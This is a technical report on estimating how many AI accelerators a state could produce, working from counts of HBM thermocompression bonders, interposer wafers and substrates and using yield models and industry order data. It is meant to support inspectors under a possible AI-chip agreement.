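# Estimating AI accelerator output from counts of packaging tools

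## What is estimated and how an AI accelerator is packaged

An AI accelerator is a finished chip package in which one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100 and B200 are examples. Developers of the largest AI models use thousands of accelerators, so the number a state holds is a rough measure of how much AI work it could do. Outsiders find that number hard to observe because an accelerator fits in a coat pocket and a large plant can ship many thousands in a month. The machines that assemble accelerators are bulky and far fewer, and they rarely move.

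An outsider can therefore try to estimate how many accelerators a state could have made by counting the tools and materials and multiplying by what each can process. The natural user of such an estimate is a party to an agreement limiting AI chips, whose inspectors may enter a plant and count its tools but cannot watch every chip leave. No such agreement is in force, though *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one that would monitor production from memory and logic fabrication through packaging. Export-control officials have a related interest, as the United States already restricts sales of HBM and of equipment for making it, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Whether a hidden stock of accelerators would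 matter militarily is a separate question, which no one can answer without an estimate of its size.

Counts of memory and packaging tools are a better starting point for estimating accelerator output than counts of the lithography machines that print logic dies, because nearly everything the memory and packaging tools produce goes into accelerators. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that manufacturers make HBM and advanced packaging almost exclusively for AI, while phones, PCs and networking equipment compete with AI for advanced logic. It estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the relevant packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production.

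### The packaging sequence

Accelerators require unusual manufacturing steps because the processor and memory are hard to wire together. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that over a thousand wires run between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, and that neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can carry wiring that dense. Manufacturers therefore put a special wiring layer underneath the processor and memory. The memory must also sit right against the edge of the logic die, and designers need two of the four edges for other connections, so manufacturers stack the memory vertically to save room.

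An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies piled on a base die and joined by vertical connections. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports the process that the Korean memory maker SK hynix described at an engineering conference. The company etches holes in the silicon and fills them with copper to form the connections, then thins the wafers, processes their back sides and cuts them into dies. A part in HBM4, the newest generation, has more than 20,000 of these connections and is 775 micrometers tall.

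The tool to count at the stacking step is the thermocompression bonder, a machine that joins one die to another, or to a wafer, with heat and pressure. Stack height is the number of DRAM dies in the finished stack, excluding the base die. A 12-high stack therefore takes twelve bonds, one between the base die and the lowest DRAM die and eleven between the DRAM dies. The HBM4 standard allows heights from 4 to 16.

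How directly a count of bonders translates into a count of stacks depends on the process. Eitan's white paper for the bonder maker ASMPT, *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, distinguishes two processes that memory makers use in volume. In the first, the bonder works on one die at a time, forming its joints and filling the gap beneath it with a film already in place. In the second, the manufacturer melts all the solder bumps in the stack at once, then fills the gaps with a molding compound. Counting bonders gives the most direct estimate of stack output for the first process, because each die takes a full bonding cycle.

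Memory makers buy few enough of these machines that an inspector could count them by hand. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed Korean press reports that Micron had ordered around 50 bonders from Hanmi Semiconductor, and that Hanmi held 90 percent of the market for HBM3E bonders. If that share is roughly right, Hanmi's sales records would be a useful check on a count made in the plants.

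The memory maker tests each stack before the next step, and the share that passes is the stack yield. According to ServeTheHome, SK hynix tests at this point so that defective stacks do not take up expensive space there.

That next step joins memory to logic on an interposer, the thin wiring layer that connects logic dies and HBM stacks inside a package. The dominant process is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls it a "chip-last" process, meaning that TSMC makes the interposer before adding the dies. This order helps an inspector, who can count interposer wafers separately before anyone puts costly dies on them. Workers then place the dies side by side on the interposer and bond them with tiny solder bumps. Each package that enters assembly is a package start, whether or not it later passes its tests.

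TSMC's *CoWoS®* describes three versions of the interposer, all of which an inspector would need to recognize. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon of up to about 2,700 square millimeters. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, and CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in a molded layer, which allows larger packages. Nvidia's B200 uses CoWoS-L, so an inspector who counted only solid silicon interposers would miss it.

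After wafer-level assembly, the packager cuts the wafer into individual pieces and attaches each to an ABF substrate, a layered board named for its insulating material, Ajinomoto Build-up Film. The substrate sits under the interposer and connects the package to the circuit board. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* describes this sequence. Every package needs a substrate, so an inspector can count substrates in the storeroom or in delivery records.

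Inspectors can count machines at this step too. Some packagers attach chips to substrates with thermocompression bonders, but these are a different type from the ones that stack HBM. I-Connect007's *ASMPT Wins New Orders for Nineteen Chip-to-Substrate TCB Tools* describes one such order for AI chips, and ASMPT announced another, for 15 tools, in December 2025. An inspector who counted these machines as HBM bonders would overestimate how much memory the state can make.

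The final steps are encapsulation, adding cooling hardware and testing. The packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that pass. Inspectors could also count test equipment, but if they could reliably count the finished packages at this stage, they would have little need for an estimate.

The number of accelerators a bonding line can support depends on how many DRAM dies each accelerator uses. When the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Nvidia B200, it found two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, each with eight DRAM dies above a separate controller die, for a total of 64 DRAM dies, as Semiconductor Digest reported. For the later B300, TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes Micron stacks of twelve DRAM dies holding 36 gigabytes each. Epoch AI gives the B300 a total of 288 gigabytes, which implies eight stacks and 96 DRAM dies. A bonding line that switched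 from B200 stacks to B300 stacks, with nothing else changed, would support a third fewer accelerators.

### Capacity, output and two ways to hide accelerators

A tool count alone supports only a claim about capacity, which is how much the tools could make in a given period. Actual output is lower whenever a bonder stands idle, waits for dies or runs a trial batch, so capacity is an upper limit on output. To estimate output, an inspector also needs to know how long the tools ran. A stockpile is accumulated output, so its size also depends on when each tool started work, and a hundred bonders seen today could have been running for three weeks or three years.

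Comparing tool counts with shipments requires accounting for the delay between packaging and shipping. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that its logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before it ships. Accelerators that ship at the end of June therefore entered packaging around the start of May. If a plant adds tools every month, comparing June's shipments with June's tool count would make the plant look less productive than it is, or make it look as if an honest operator's accelerators had gone missing.

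A state could hide accelerators by diversion, which means secretly taking some of a declared plant's output. Inspectors would look for diversion by subtracting the plant's declared output from its estimated output. The error in the estimate grows with the plant's total output, so a small diversion could fall within it. If the estimate could be wrong by a tenth, a state could divert nearly a tenth of production without being detected this way.

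An undeclared line, meaning a plant that inspectors do not know of, requires a different calculation because there is no declared output to subtract. The inspector starts with tools missing from the books, such as bonders that a manufacturer sold and nobody has located, and multiplies their number by what one tool can produce. A 10% error in output per tool matters little here, because it affects only the estimate of hidden production and is too small to change the conclusion that a hidden line exists. The number of missing tools is harder to establish. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers both declared and undeclared lines by requiring monitors to follow every new AI chip until it is installed and to prevent unmonitored supply chains from forming.

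A wholly undeclared supply chain would need a covert fab. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such fabs are too large and complex to build in secret. This may not hold for a building that contains only bonders and assembly equipment. Such a building could use dies diverted from a declared fab. The state would then be both diverting dies and packaging them in secret, so inspectors would need both calculations.

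### The basic equation

For memory, which is where the bonders come in, the estimate is a chain of multiplications and divisions, read from left to right:

finished accelerators = bonders × throughput × productive hours ÷ stack height × stack yield ÷ stacks per accelerator × packaging yield

Throughput is the number of dies one tool bonds per productive hour. Productive hours are calendar hours multiplied by utilization, the share of those hours in which a tool does productive work. The first three terms together give the number of DRAM dies bonded. Dividing by stack height converts dies to stacks, and multiplying by the stack yield removes the stacks that fail their test. Dividing by the number of stacks in each accelerator gives the number of package starts that the memory can supply. Multiplying by the packaging yield removes the packages that fail at the end.

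Some of these quantities are much easier for an inspector to learn than others. An inspector can count the bonders on the factory floor, and can find the stack height and the number of stacks by taking apart one finished accelerator, at least for that product. The operator knows the throughput, hours and yields, but the inspector mostly has to infer them. A 10 percent error in any of these changes the estimate about as much as a 10 percent error in the bonder count.

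Memory is also only one of the things an accelerator needs. A package start takes a full set of stacks, a piece of interposer, a substrate and a set of logic dies (two dies, for the B200), and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. The fuller version of the equation is therefore:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator; interposer wafers × packages per interposer wafer; ABF substrates; sets of logic dies)

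Different terms are smallest at different times. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in the world market from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded, HBM became the scarce input during 2025, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic was less of a constraint because AI chip designers could outbid other buyers for wafers. A particular state may face a different bottleneck. A state cut off from advanced lithography might have more bonders than it needs and too few logic dies, so a count of its bonders would overstate how many accelerators it could make.

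Stacks stockpiled in earlier periods can instead make the estimate too low, because the bonder equation covers only the stacks a state makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US controls closed off that trade. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough memory for 875,000 accelerators without any bonding in China. An inspector would have to add any stockpile to the output of domestic bonders before looking for the smallest term.

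### An invented example

The following inputs belong to an invented state. They are round numbers for easy arithmetic and describe no real country or company.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Thermocompression bonders for HBM | 100 |
| Throughput | 200 dies per tool per productive hour |
| Utilization | 70% of all calendar hours |
| Stack height | 12 DRAM dies |
| Yield per bond | 99% |
| HBM stacks per accelerator | 8 |
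| Packages per interposer wafer | 16 |
| Interposer wafers | 6,000 a month |
| Packaging yield | 95% |

The accelerator has the same memory layout as the B300, with eight stacks of twelve memory dies each. The 100 bonders are about twice the number in an order that Micron reportedly placed. TSMC, the market leader, does not publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI uses a range of 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2025, based on industry estimates. The invented state's interposer supply is 8 or 9 percent of that.

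Two of the inputs are easy to misuse. The throughput figure of 200 dies already refers to productive hours, so the 70 percent applies to calendar hours and should not also reduce the throughput. The 99 percent is the chance that one bond succeeds. A stack has twelve bonds and one bad bond can ruin it, so the stack yield in the equation is lower than 99 percent. The table has no entry for substrates or logic dies because the invented state has enough of both for memory or interposers to set the limit.

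## From thermocompression bonders to memory stacks

The invented example assumes a throughput of 200 dies per tool per productive hour. An inspector walking through the plant could count the bonders but could do little to confirm that rate, because the same machine can run much faster or slower depending on the process and the die, and some models have more bonding heads than others.

### One bonding cycle

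A bonder builds a stack by repeating a short cycle for each die. Its bond head, a heated tip that holds one die at a time, picks up a thinned DRAM die and aligns it with the die below to within about two micrometers. The head then lowers the die, presses it down and heats it until the solder on its bumps melts. The head cools until the solder sets, releases the die, and often has to cool further before it can pick up the next one.

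Heating and cooling take most of that time. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a set of conference slides from the toolmaker Kulicke & Soffa, describes an example cycle in which heating took 40 percent of the time, cooling took 31 percent, and handling, moving and aligning took the other 29 percent. Alignment alone took 5 percent. With those proportions, halving the mechanical time would raise throughput by about 17 percent, and halving the heating and cooling time would raise it by about 55 percent.

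Cooling is a particular problem because the head cools much more slowly than it heats. Kulicke & Soffa's heads could heat at up to 350°C per second but cool at only about 125°C per second. When the dies carried a film of underfill, the head had to drop below 80°C before picking up the next die, because the film turns tacky when warm. The company then found a way to handle the film at 150°C. On a two-headed machine, this raised the rate from 1,236 to 1,726 dies an hour, or from about 5.8 to 4.2 seconds per die on each head. A count of machines would not show this 40 percent rise in capacity.

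Inspectors should also record how many heads each machine has. The slides give a 6.9-second cycle and about 1,000 dies an hour, which implies two heads working in parallel, since one head would produce only about 520. The bonders that SK hynix ordered from ASMPT in November 2025 had two heads each, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), which relayed a report by the Korean outlet The Elec. Some Hanmi models have four, and DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's product page, advertises their "Quadruple (4x) productivity". Actual output may be lower if the heads have to wait for a shared die-handling system.

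### Film bonding and mass reflow

The two processes that memory makers use in volume put very different loads on the bonder. Samsung and Micron use the film process (TC-NCF), in which the bonder runs the full cycle for every die. SK hynix uses mass reflow with molded underfill (MR-MUF), in which the bonder only tacks each die in place until the whole stack goes into an oven. SemiAnalysis considers MR-MUF far more productive, because one batch reflow and one molding step replace a complete bonding step for every layer.

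Tacking is quicker because it avoids much of the heating and cooling. *IFTLE 370 3D-ASIP Part 3* (Garrou, 2018) summarizes a talk by Tom Strothmann of Kulicke & Soffa, who estimated that one machine could go from 1,700 to 3,500 dies an hour if it only tacked the dies and a separate step bonded the whole stack. For 12-high stacks, that would be an increase from about 140 to 290 stacks an hour. Strothmann was describing four-high stacks made with film, so his figures are only a rough guide to SK hynix's process, but tacking saves time there for the same reason.

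Hanmi's bonders work with both the mass-reflow and film processes, according to TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea’s TC Bonder* (2024), so the label on the machine does not show which process a plant uses. The surrounding equipment is a better clue, since a mass-reflow line needs ovens and molding machines after the bonders, and a film line needs equipment before them to apply the film.

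When bonders only tack dies, an inspector also has to check whether the finishing step can keep up. Mass reflow probably can, since *Advanced Packaging Part 3* (Patel, 2022) describes reflow ovens as very cheap and able to handle the output of many die-placement tools. A plant that tacks dies and then bonds the film-filled stack under a press is harder to judge, because the presses could limit output. Counting those presses as ordinary bonders would be a second mistake.

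SK hynix has thermocompression bonders to count, even though SemiAnalysis also writes that the company has "been able to sidestep" thermocompression bonding. SK hynix avoids the full bonding cycle for each die, but it still needs the machines. The same article describes how the company's production was at risk when Hanmi withdrew the engineers who serviced its bonders.

Newer processes could change the rate again. In the white paper covered earlier, Eitan describes an ASMPT process that strips oxide from the solder with plasma inside the bonder, so the solder needs no flux and there is no flux residue to clean off. ASMPT and a large memory maker have used the process to build a 16-high sample. The paper gives no hourly rate, and the plasma step could slow the bonder even if the process speeds up the line as a whole.

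Hybrid bonding, which joins copper to copper without solder bumps, would be a bigger problem for the method because it uses different machines, which a count of thermocompression bonders would miss. Its use in memory does not look imminent. ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* reports that the standards body JEDEC is considering raising the permitted height of HBM from about 775 to 900 micrometers, which could delay volume use of hybrid bonding by five years. Hanmi is aiming for 2029 or 2030. The same article describes new Hanmi thermocompression bonders that place chips on interposers. These should also be left out of the memory count.

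### Published rates

The hourly rates that toolmakers and analysts have published are mostly old, and all are well above the 200 dies an hour in the example.

| Source | Machine and process | Dies per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* | Two heads, film, pickup at 80°C | 1,236 |
| *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* | Two heads, film, pickup at 150°C | 1,726 |
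| *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* | Die dipped in flux | About 1,000 |
| *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* | Flux applied to the surface below | Over 1,500, demonstrated |
| Garrou | Film, full bond for each die | 1,700 |
| Garrou | Film, tacking only | 3,500, projected |
| Patel | Advanced bonders in general | 500 to 1,000 |

Patel's range is the most recent, but it dates from January 2022 and comes from an article mainly about Intel, which uses these machines to package processors. He warns that the numbers vary widely with the trade-off between accuracy and speed.

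Comparable figures for the tools that now stack HBM3E and HBM4 do not seem to be public. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Hanmi's current model for HBM4 is the TC Bonder 4. SK hynix has since bought an upgraded version. Makers promote these machines mostly on accuracy and on productivity relative to older models.

Newer tools could be faster or slower than those of 2016. Heaters have improved, and Eitan expects the next generation to heat and cool even faster. But the work has also become more delicate. Evertiq (2025) reports that HBM4 has 2,048 data connections through the stack, twice as many as the previous generation, and that ASMPT wants to tighten placement accuracy from under 2 micrometers to under 0.8. Aligning a thin die more precisely and heating it more gently usually takes longer.

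### The example at three stack heights

Multiplying the example's bonders, throughput and utilization by the 8,760 hours in a year gives:

100 × 200 × 8,760 × 0.70 = 122.6 million bonds a year

Each 12-high stack takes twelve bonds, so the tools can build 10.2 million stacks a year before any losses from failed bonds. With eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough memory for about 1.28 million accelerators. Each bonder can build about 102,000 stacks a year, enough for nearly 12,800 accelerators.

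If the same tools built shorter or taller stacks at the same rate per die, the results would be:

| Stack height | Bonds a year | Stacks a year | Sets of eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 122.6 million | 15.3 million | 1.92 million |
| 12 | 122.6 million | 10.2 million | 1.28 million |
| 16 | 122.6 million | 7.7 million | 0.96 million |

An inspector who assumed 12-high stacks would underestimate the number of stacks by a third if the plant was making 8-high ones, and overestimate it by a third if the plant was making 16-high ones.

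The total memory is the same in every row. A 12-high HBM3E stack holds 36 gigabytes, or 3 gigabytes per die, so 122.6 million of these dies hold about 368 million gigabytes however the plant arranges them. A count of bonders therefore gives a better estimate of how much memory a state can stack than of how many accelerators it can equip. To equip as many accelerators as possible with a fixed set of bonders, a state could choose short stacks and accept less memory in each.

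Higher-capacity dies make even total memory harder to estimate from bonder counts. HBM4 allows dies of 32 gigabits (4 gigabytes) as well as 24 gigabits. Twelve of the 32-gigabit dies hold 48 gigabytes, as much as sixteen of the 24-gigabit ones, and take four fewer bonds. Hanmi is also developing a Wide TC Bonder, which Chiang now expects in 2027, for memory dies with a larger area. If memory makers adopt these wider dies, each bond will add more memory, though it could take longer to make.

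Dividing by stack height also assumes that the top die takes no longer to bond than the bottom one. Strothmann's talk partly supports this for the film process, where the hardened film holds the lower dies at a fixed spacing and engineers can tune the bond regardless of a die's position. When a plant fully bonds each die without film, heat from one bond can remelt the joints underneath and let the thin dies warp. Tall stacks made that way might need slower cycles, in which case the 16-high row would overestimate stack output.

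### Inferring tool counts from orders

Inspectors who cannot enter a plant may still be able to estimate its number of bonders from purchases. In June 2026, Hanmi disclosed in a regulatory filing that SK hynix had ordered bonders worth 44.2 billion won (US$28.7 million), for delivery by early September. The Korea Herald reported that one bonder typically costs around 3 billion won, so industry watchers put the order at about 15 machines. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) also gives 15, but it assumes the same price, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

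The estimate depends heavily on the price of 3 billion won per bonder. The seven ASMPT machines that SK hynix ordered in November 2025 cost about 4 billion won each, and at that price 44.2 billion won would buy 11 bonders. MarketPublishers, which sells market-research reports, gives an average price of $1.2 million for HBM bonders in 2024, which would put the order at about 24. Fifteen is still the best estimate, because the 3 billion won price is for Hanmi's own machines. That price also fits an earlier order. In January 2026, Hanmi sold SK hynix 9.65 billion won of equipment, and Park (박) reported the order as about three machines in *한미반도체, SK하이닉스에 96억원 규모 TC 본더 공급*.

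Prices also change. In 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Hanmi had raised its prices for SK hynix by 25 to 28 percent. If 3 billion won is the price after that increase, the earlier price was about 2.4 billion, and dividing the value of an older order by 3 billion would undercount the machines by about a fifth.

A delivered bonder may also sit unused. Park reports that SK hynix signed contracts in 2025 for 80.5 billion won of equipment from Hanwha Semitech, a newer Korean supplier, enough for about 27 machines at 3 billion won each. In December 2025, The Elec's sources said none of Hanwha's bonders were in use, while about 50 machines from other suppliers were making HBM4. An estimate based on contracts alone would have included output from all 27.

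Even people close to the industry disagree about which machines work. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2025 that a batch of ASMPT bonders ordered the previous autumn did not work for SK hynix's 12-high HBM3E. By December, according to TrendForce's summary of The Elec, SK hynix was crediting ASMPT's machines with helping it mass-produce that product. SK hynix may have got the machines working in the meantime, or one of the accounts may be wrong, and an inspector with only the purchase records could not tell which.

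Forecast orders are weaker evidence than signed contracts. The Elec also expected SK hynix to order roughly 100 bonders in March 2026. The January and June orders from Hanmi total about 18. ASMPT and Hanwha may have received others, but an analyst who added 100 machines to the fleet because of the forecast would have had little evidence for them.

### A check against world output

The example assumes 200 dies per productive hour, but the published rates run from 500 to 3,500. One way to test which is more realistic is to divide the number of dies the industry bonded in a year by the number of bonders it had.

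Micron put the world HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion. To convert dollars into memory, this calculation assumes a price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, with $15 as the middle value. Actual prices vary by generation and contract. At $15, sales of $35 billion equal about 2.3 billion gigabytes. The Asia Business Daily's *'Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War'... TC Bonder Equipment Companies Clash* gives 36 gigabytes as the capacity of Samsung's 12-high HBM3E stack. If all the memory had come in stacks of that size, the total would be 65 million stacks and 778 million bonds. A mix of 8-high and 12-high stacks would require the same number of bonds, provided each die holds 3 gigabytes.

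The number of bonders is harder to establish, and has to come from scattered reports of orders and deliveries. SK hynix ordered 208.7 billion won of bonders from Hanmi between the second half of 2023 and March 2024, by The Asia Business Daily's figures, and TrendForce reported a further contract of about $108 million that June. Samsung's equipment subsidiary SEMES had delivered nearly 100 bonders in the year to June 2024. Micron bought dozens in 2024 and about 50 in 2025. Taking "dozens" to mean anything from 24 to 60 gives this rough count:

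| Buyer | Supplier and period | Bonders |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Hanmi, mid-2023 to June 2024 | 119 to 149 |
| SK hynix | ASMPT, October 2024 | 24 to 60 |
| SK hynix | Hanmi, 2025 | 18 |
| SK hynix | Hanwha, 2025 | 0 to 27 |
| Samsung | SEMES, mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 100 |
| Micron | Hanmi, 2024 | 24 to 60 |
| Micron | Hanmi, 2025 | 50 |
| Total | | 335 to 464 |

The table leaves out bonders from before mid-2023, SEMES's later deliveries and the machines Samsung buys from the Japanese firms Toray and Shinkawa. It also counts machines that arrived during 2025 as if they had run all year. A range of 300 to 600 working bonders, averaged over 2025, allows for errors in both directions.

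Hanmi's revenue helps to test that range. TrendForce's report on the June 2026 order put its value, 44.2 billion won, at 7.7 percent of Hanmi's 2025 revenue, which implies revenue of about 574 billion won. Even if all of that had come from bonders at 3 billion won each, Hanmi would have sold only about 190. Park gives Hanmi 71.2 percent of the bonder market, so the world would have added at most about 270 that year, assuming other suppliers charged similar prices. Hanmi had planned capacity for 420 bonders a year by 2025, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch 2.5D TC Bonders, Eyeing Strong Growth in 2024-26* (2024). An estimate based on that capacity would have counted more than twice as many Hanmi machines as the revenue allows.

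Two published totals are less useful. MarketPublishers counts 152 HBM bonders sold worldwide in 2024, worth about $182 million at its average price. SK hynix's orders from Hanmi in the first half of that year alone were worth slightly more, so the total looks too low unless many deliveries slipped into 2025. ASMPT advertises more than 500 thermocompression systems in production worldwide, but that count includes systems for all uses. Intel alone owned nearly 300 thermocompression bonders in 2022, by Patel's account, and was not using them to stack memory.

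Dividing the bonds by the bonders, and borrowing the example's 70 percent utilization, gives the following number of dies per bonder per productive hour:

| Assumed price per gigabyte | 300 bonders | 450 bonders | 600 bonders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 630 | 420 | 320 |
| $15 | 420 | 280 | 210 |
| $20 | 320 | 210 | 160 |

The example's 200 is in the lower part of this range, about 30 percent below the middle value. It is a cautious assumption, and a real industry with the same number of bonders might well produce more. The top of the range is four times the bottom because the price and the fleet size are both uncertain.

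Even so, the check almost rules out the higher published rates as averages for HBM production. If every bonder had placed 1,236 dies per productive hour, about 100 bonders could have made all the HBM sold in 2025, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. SEMES delivered nearly that many to Samsung in a single year. Patel's lower figure of 500 is possible if HBM was cheap and the fleet was small. At his upper figure of 1,000, fewer than 200 bonders would have been enough even at $10 a gigabyte, which is hard to reconcile with the orders.

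The real average is lower than the brochure rate for several reasons. The brochure rate is for a machine that always has a die ready and is never interrupted. Kulicke & Soffa listed a "sprint" rate of 3,000 dies an hour for a two-headed machine of 2015, more than twice the 1,236 it reported for film bonding with pickup at 80°C. In production, the film must be heated in a controlled way to avoid trapping voids, and the machine may also inspect dies for cracks and contamination. Some bonders sit idle or run trial batches. The calculation also leaves out dies in stacks that later failed, because it starts from sales.

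Some of these losses slow the bonder while it runs, and others stop it. The world figures cannot separate the two, because they give only output per calendar hour, which is about 197 dies per bonder in the middle case, against 140 in the example. At the assumed 70 percent utilization, the middle case works out to about 280 dies per productive hour. If the industry's true utilization was 50 percent, the rate would be about 395, with the same annual number of stacks. An inspector who takes a rate from this check therefore has to use it with the same 70 percent utilization, because using a figure from another source would count some losses twice or leave them out.

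The world average also mixes SK hynix's mass reflow with the slower film bonding at Samsung and Micron. SK hynix has a large share of the market, so a state that uses only film bonding would probably get fewer dies from each bonder than the table suggests.

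## Yield losses from bonded die to finished accelerator

The 100 bonders in the invented example can build 10.2 million 12-high stacks a year, but some of those stacks will not work, and the packager will lose more when it joins the good ones to logic dies. An inspector who ignored both losses would overestimate the example's output by about 19 percent.

### How losses grow with stack height

If each bond succeeds with probability y, independently of the others, the share of n-high stacks in which every bond works is:

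stack yield = yⁿ

| Yield per bond | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 98% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 72.4% |
| 97% | 78.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% |

Small errors in the yield per bond become large errors in the stack yield. For 12-high stacks, a drop from 99 to 98 percent per bond nearly doubles the number of failed stacks and leaves about 11 percent fewer good ones. To estimate the stack yield to within one percentage point, an inspector would need to know the yield per bond to within about a tenth of a point.

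The formula gives the share of stacks that survive, but the number of good stacks also depends on how soon the plant detects a bad bond. The example assumes that the bonder finishes every stack, even those with a bad bond. If a plant could detect each bad bond immediately and abandon the stack, the average 12-high stack would take 11.4 bonds instead of 12 at a 99 percent yield per bond. The same tools would make almost 6 percent more good stacks.

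### Where the formula fails

SemiAnalysis uses the same formula, with a slightly lower result of 87 percent for 12-high stacks, and warns that it is "overly simplified". The formula counts only bond failures, but the dies can also be defective. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, one unrecoverable defect in one die ruins the whole stack, so memory makers try to stack only dies that have passed their tests. The tests still miss some faulty dies. If one in 200 of the dies that passed were faulty, the 12-high yield at 99 percent per bond would fall from 88.6 to 83.5 percent. SemiAnalysis thinks making the dies causes more yield problems than stacking them, partly because the vertical connections have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack.

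Bonding also gets harder as the stack grows. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* says HBM dies are roughly 1/25th as thick as conventional DRAM, which makes them prone to warping, and describes a growing risk of misalignment and bonding defects between 12 and 16 layers. Applied Materials sells equipment to control warpage, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but SemiAnalysis gives a similar account. A slight tilt that is harmless in the first few layers can accumulate and become unacceptable near the top. If the first twelve bonds each succeeded 99 percent of the time and the last four only 97 percent, a 16-high stack would have a yield of 78.5 percent, compared with 85.1 percent if all sixteen succeeded 99 percent of the time. TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025) cites a Korean press report that thermocompression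 bonding has yield problems beyond 16 layers.

The bonding process also affects yield. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, writes that mass reflow controls warpage less well than film bonding, and that SK hynix added a temporary bonding step to deal with this. A plant that used mass reflow without that step might have a much lower yield with the same bonders.

Taller stacks do not always have lower yields in practice. Han and Wang, in *Micron's 12-high HBM yield performance surpasses 8-high*, report that Micron, one of the three leading makers, had higher yields for its 12-high stacks than for its 8-high ones. The formula cannot produce that result with a single yield per bond, so Micron must have had better dies, bonding or repair in its 12-high product. An inspector therefore could not calculate the yield of a plant's 12-high stacks from the yield of its 8-high stacks alone.

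Failures also come in batches. A badly adjusted bond head can spoil stack after stack until someone notices, and in mass reflow one bad pass through the oven can damage many joints at once. For a given average yield per bond, batching raises the stack yield because more of the failures fall in stacks that are already lost. Suppose 99.9 percent of bonds succeed on nine days out of ten and 90.9 percent on the tenth. The average is 99 percent, but 92.1 percent of 12-high stacks survive, compared with 88.6 percent if every bond had the same 99 percent chance of success.

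Repair circuits also help. Designers include spare memory cells and spare vertical connections, which the maker can switch on when a test finds a fault. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, an HBM chip has about 3,000 vertical connections. If a bond had to join all 3,000 without a fault, a 99 percent yield would allow only about one connection in 300,000 to fail. With spares, a bond can contain a few faults and still count as good.

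A memory stack that fails its specification may still be useful. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that HBM3E samples from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, performed more like the older HBM3 in testing. A state short of memory could run slow stacks at a lower speed in its accelerators. An inspector who counted only stacks that met the full specification would then underestimate the number of accelerators, though the ones with slow stacks would be less capable.

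### Reported stack yields

Published yields are hard to compare because they often cover different parts of the process. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* relayed Korean press reports that Samsung's HBM4 yield had risen from below 60 percent in February to 80 percent, and that SK hynix's was also in the 80 percent range. Three months later, 조, in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*, put SK hynix's HBM4 yield in the mid-60s.

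조 gives a cumulative yield, which includes losses in making the DRAM dies as well as in stacking and final testing, so SK hynix's yield had not necessarily fallen. A company that lost a fifth of its dies before stacking and then a fifth of its stacks would have a cumulative yield of 64 percent. Both reports could therefore be right, but neither gives enough detail to be sure.

An inspector working from a count of bonders should use a yield that excludes dies lost before stacking, because those dies never reach a bonder. The cumulative yield includes those losses. With the losses just described, an inspector who used the cumulative yield of 64 percent instead of 80 percent would underestimate the number of good stacks by a fifth.

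New producers appear to have much lower yields. Reuters, citing two people familiar with CXMT's plans, puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, against around 70 percent at SK hynix. If both figures cover the same losses, CXMT gets about 30 to 40 percent as many good stacks as SK hynix from the same number of attempts. DonanımHaber gives 25 to 30 percent for CXMT's 8-high HBM3, but adds that about 80 percent of chips reportedly fail final quality approval. The yield of that product could therefore be 30 percent or 20 percent, depending on which test the inspector uses.

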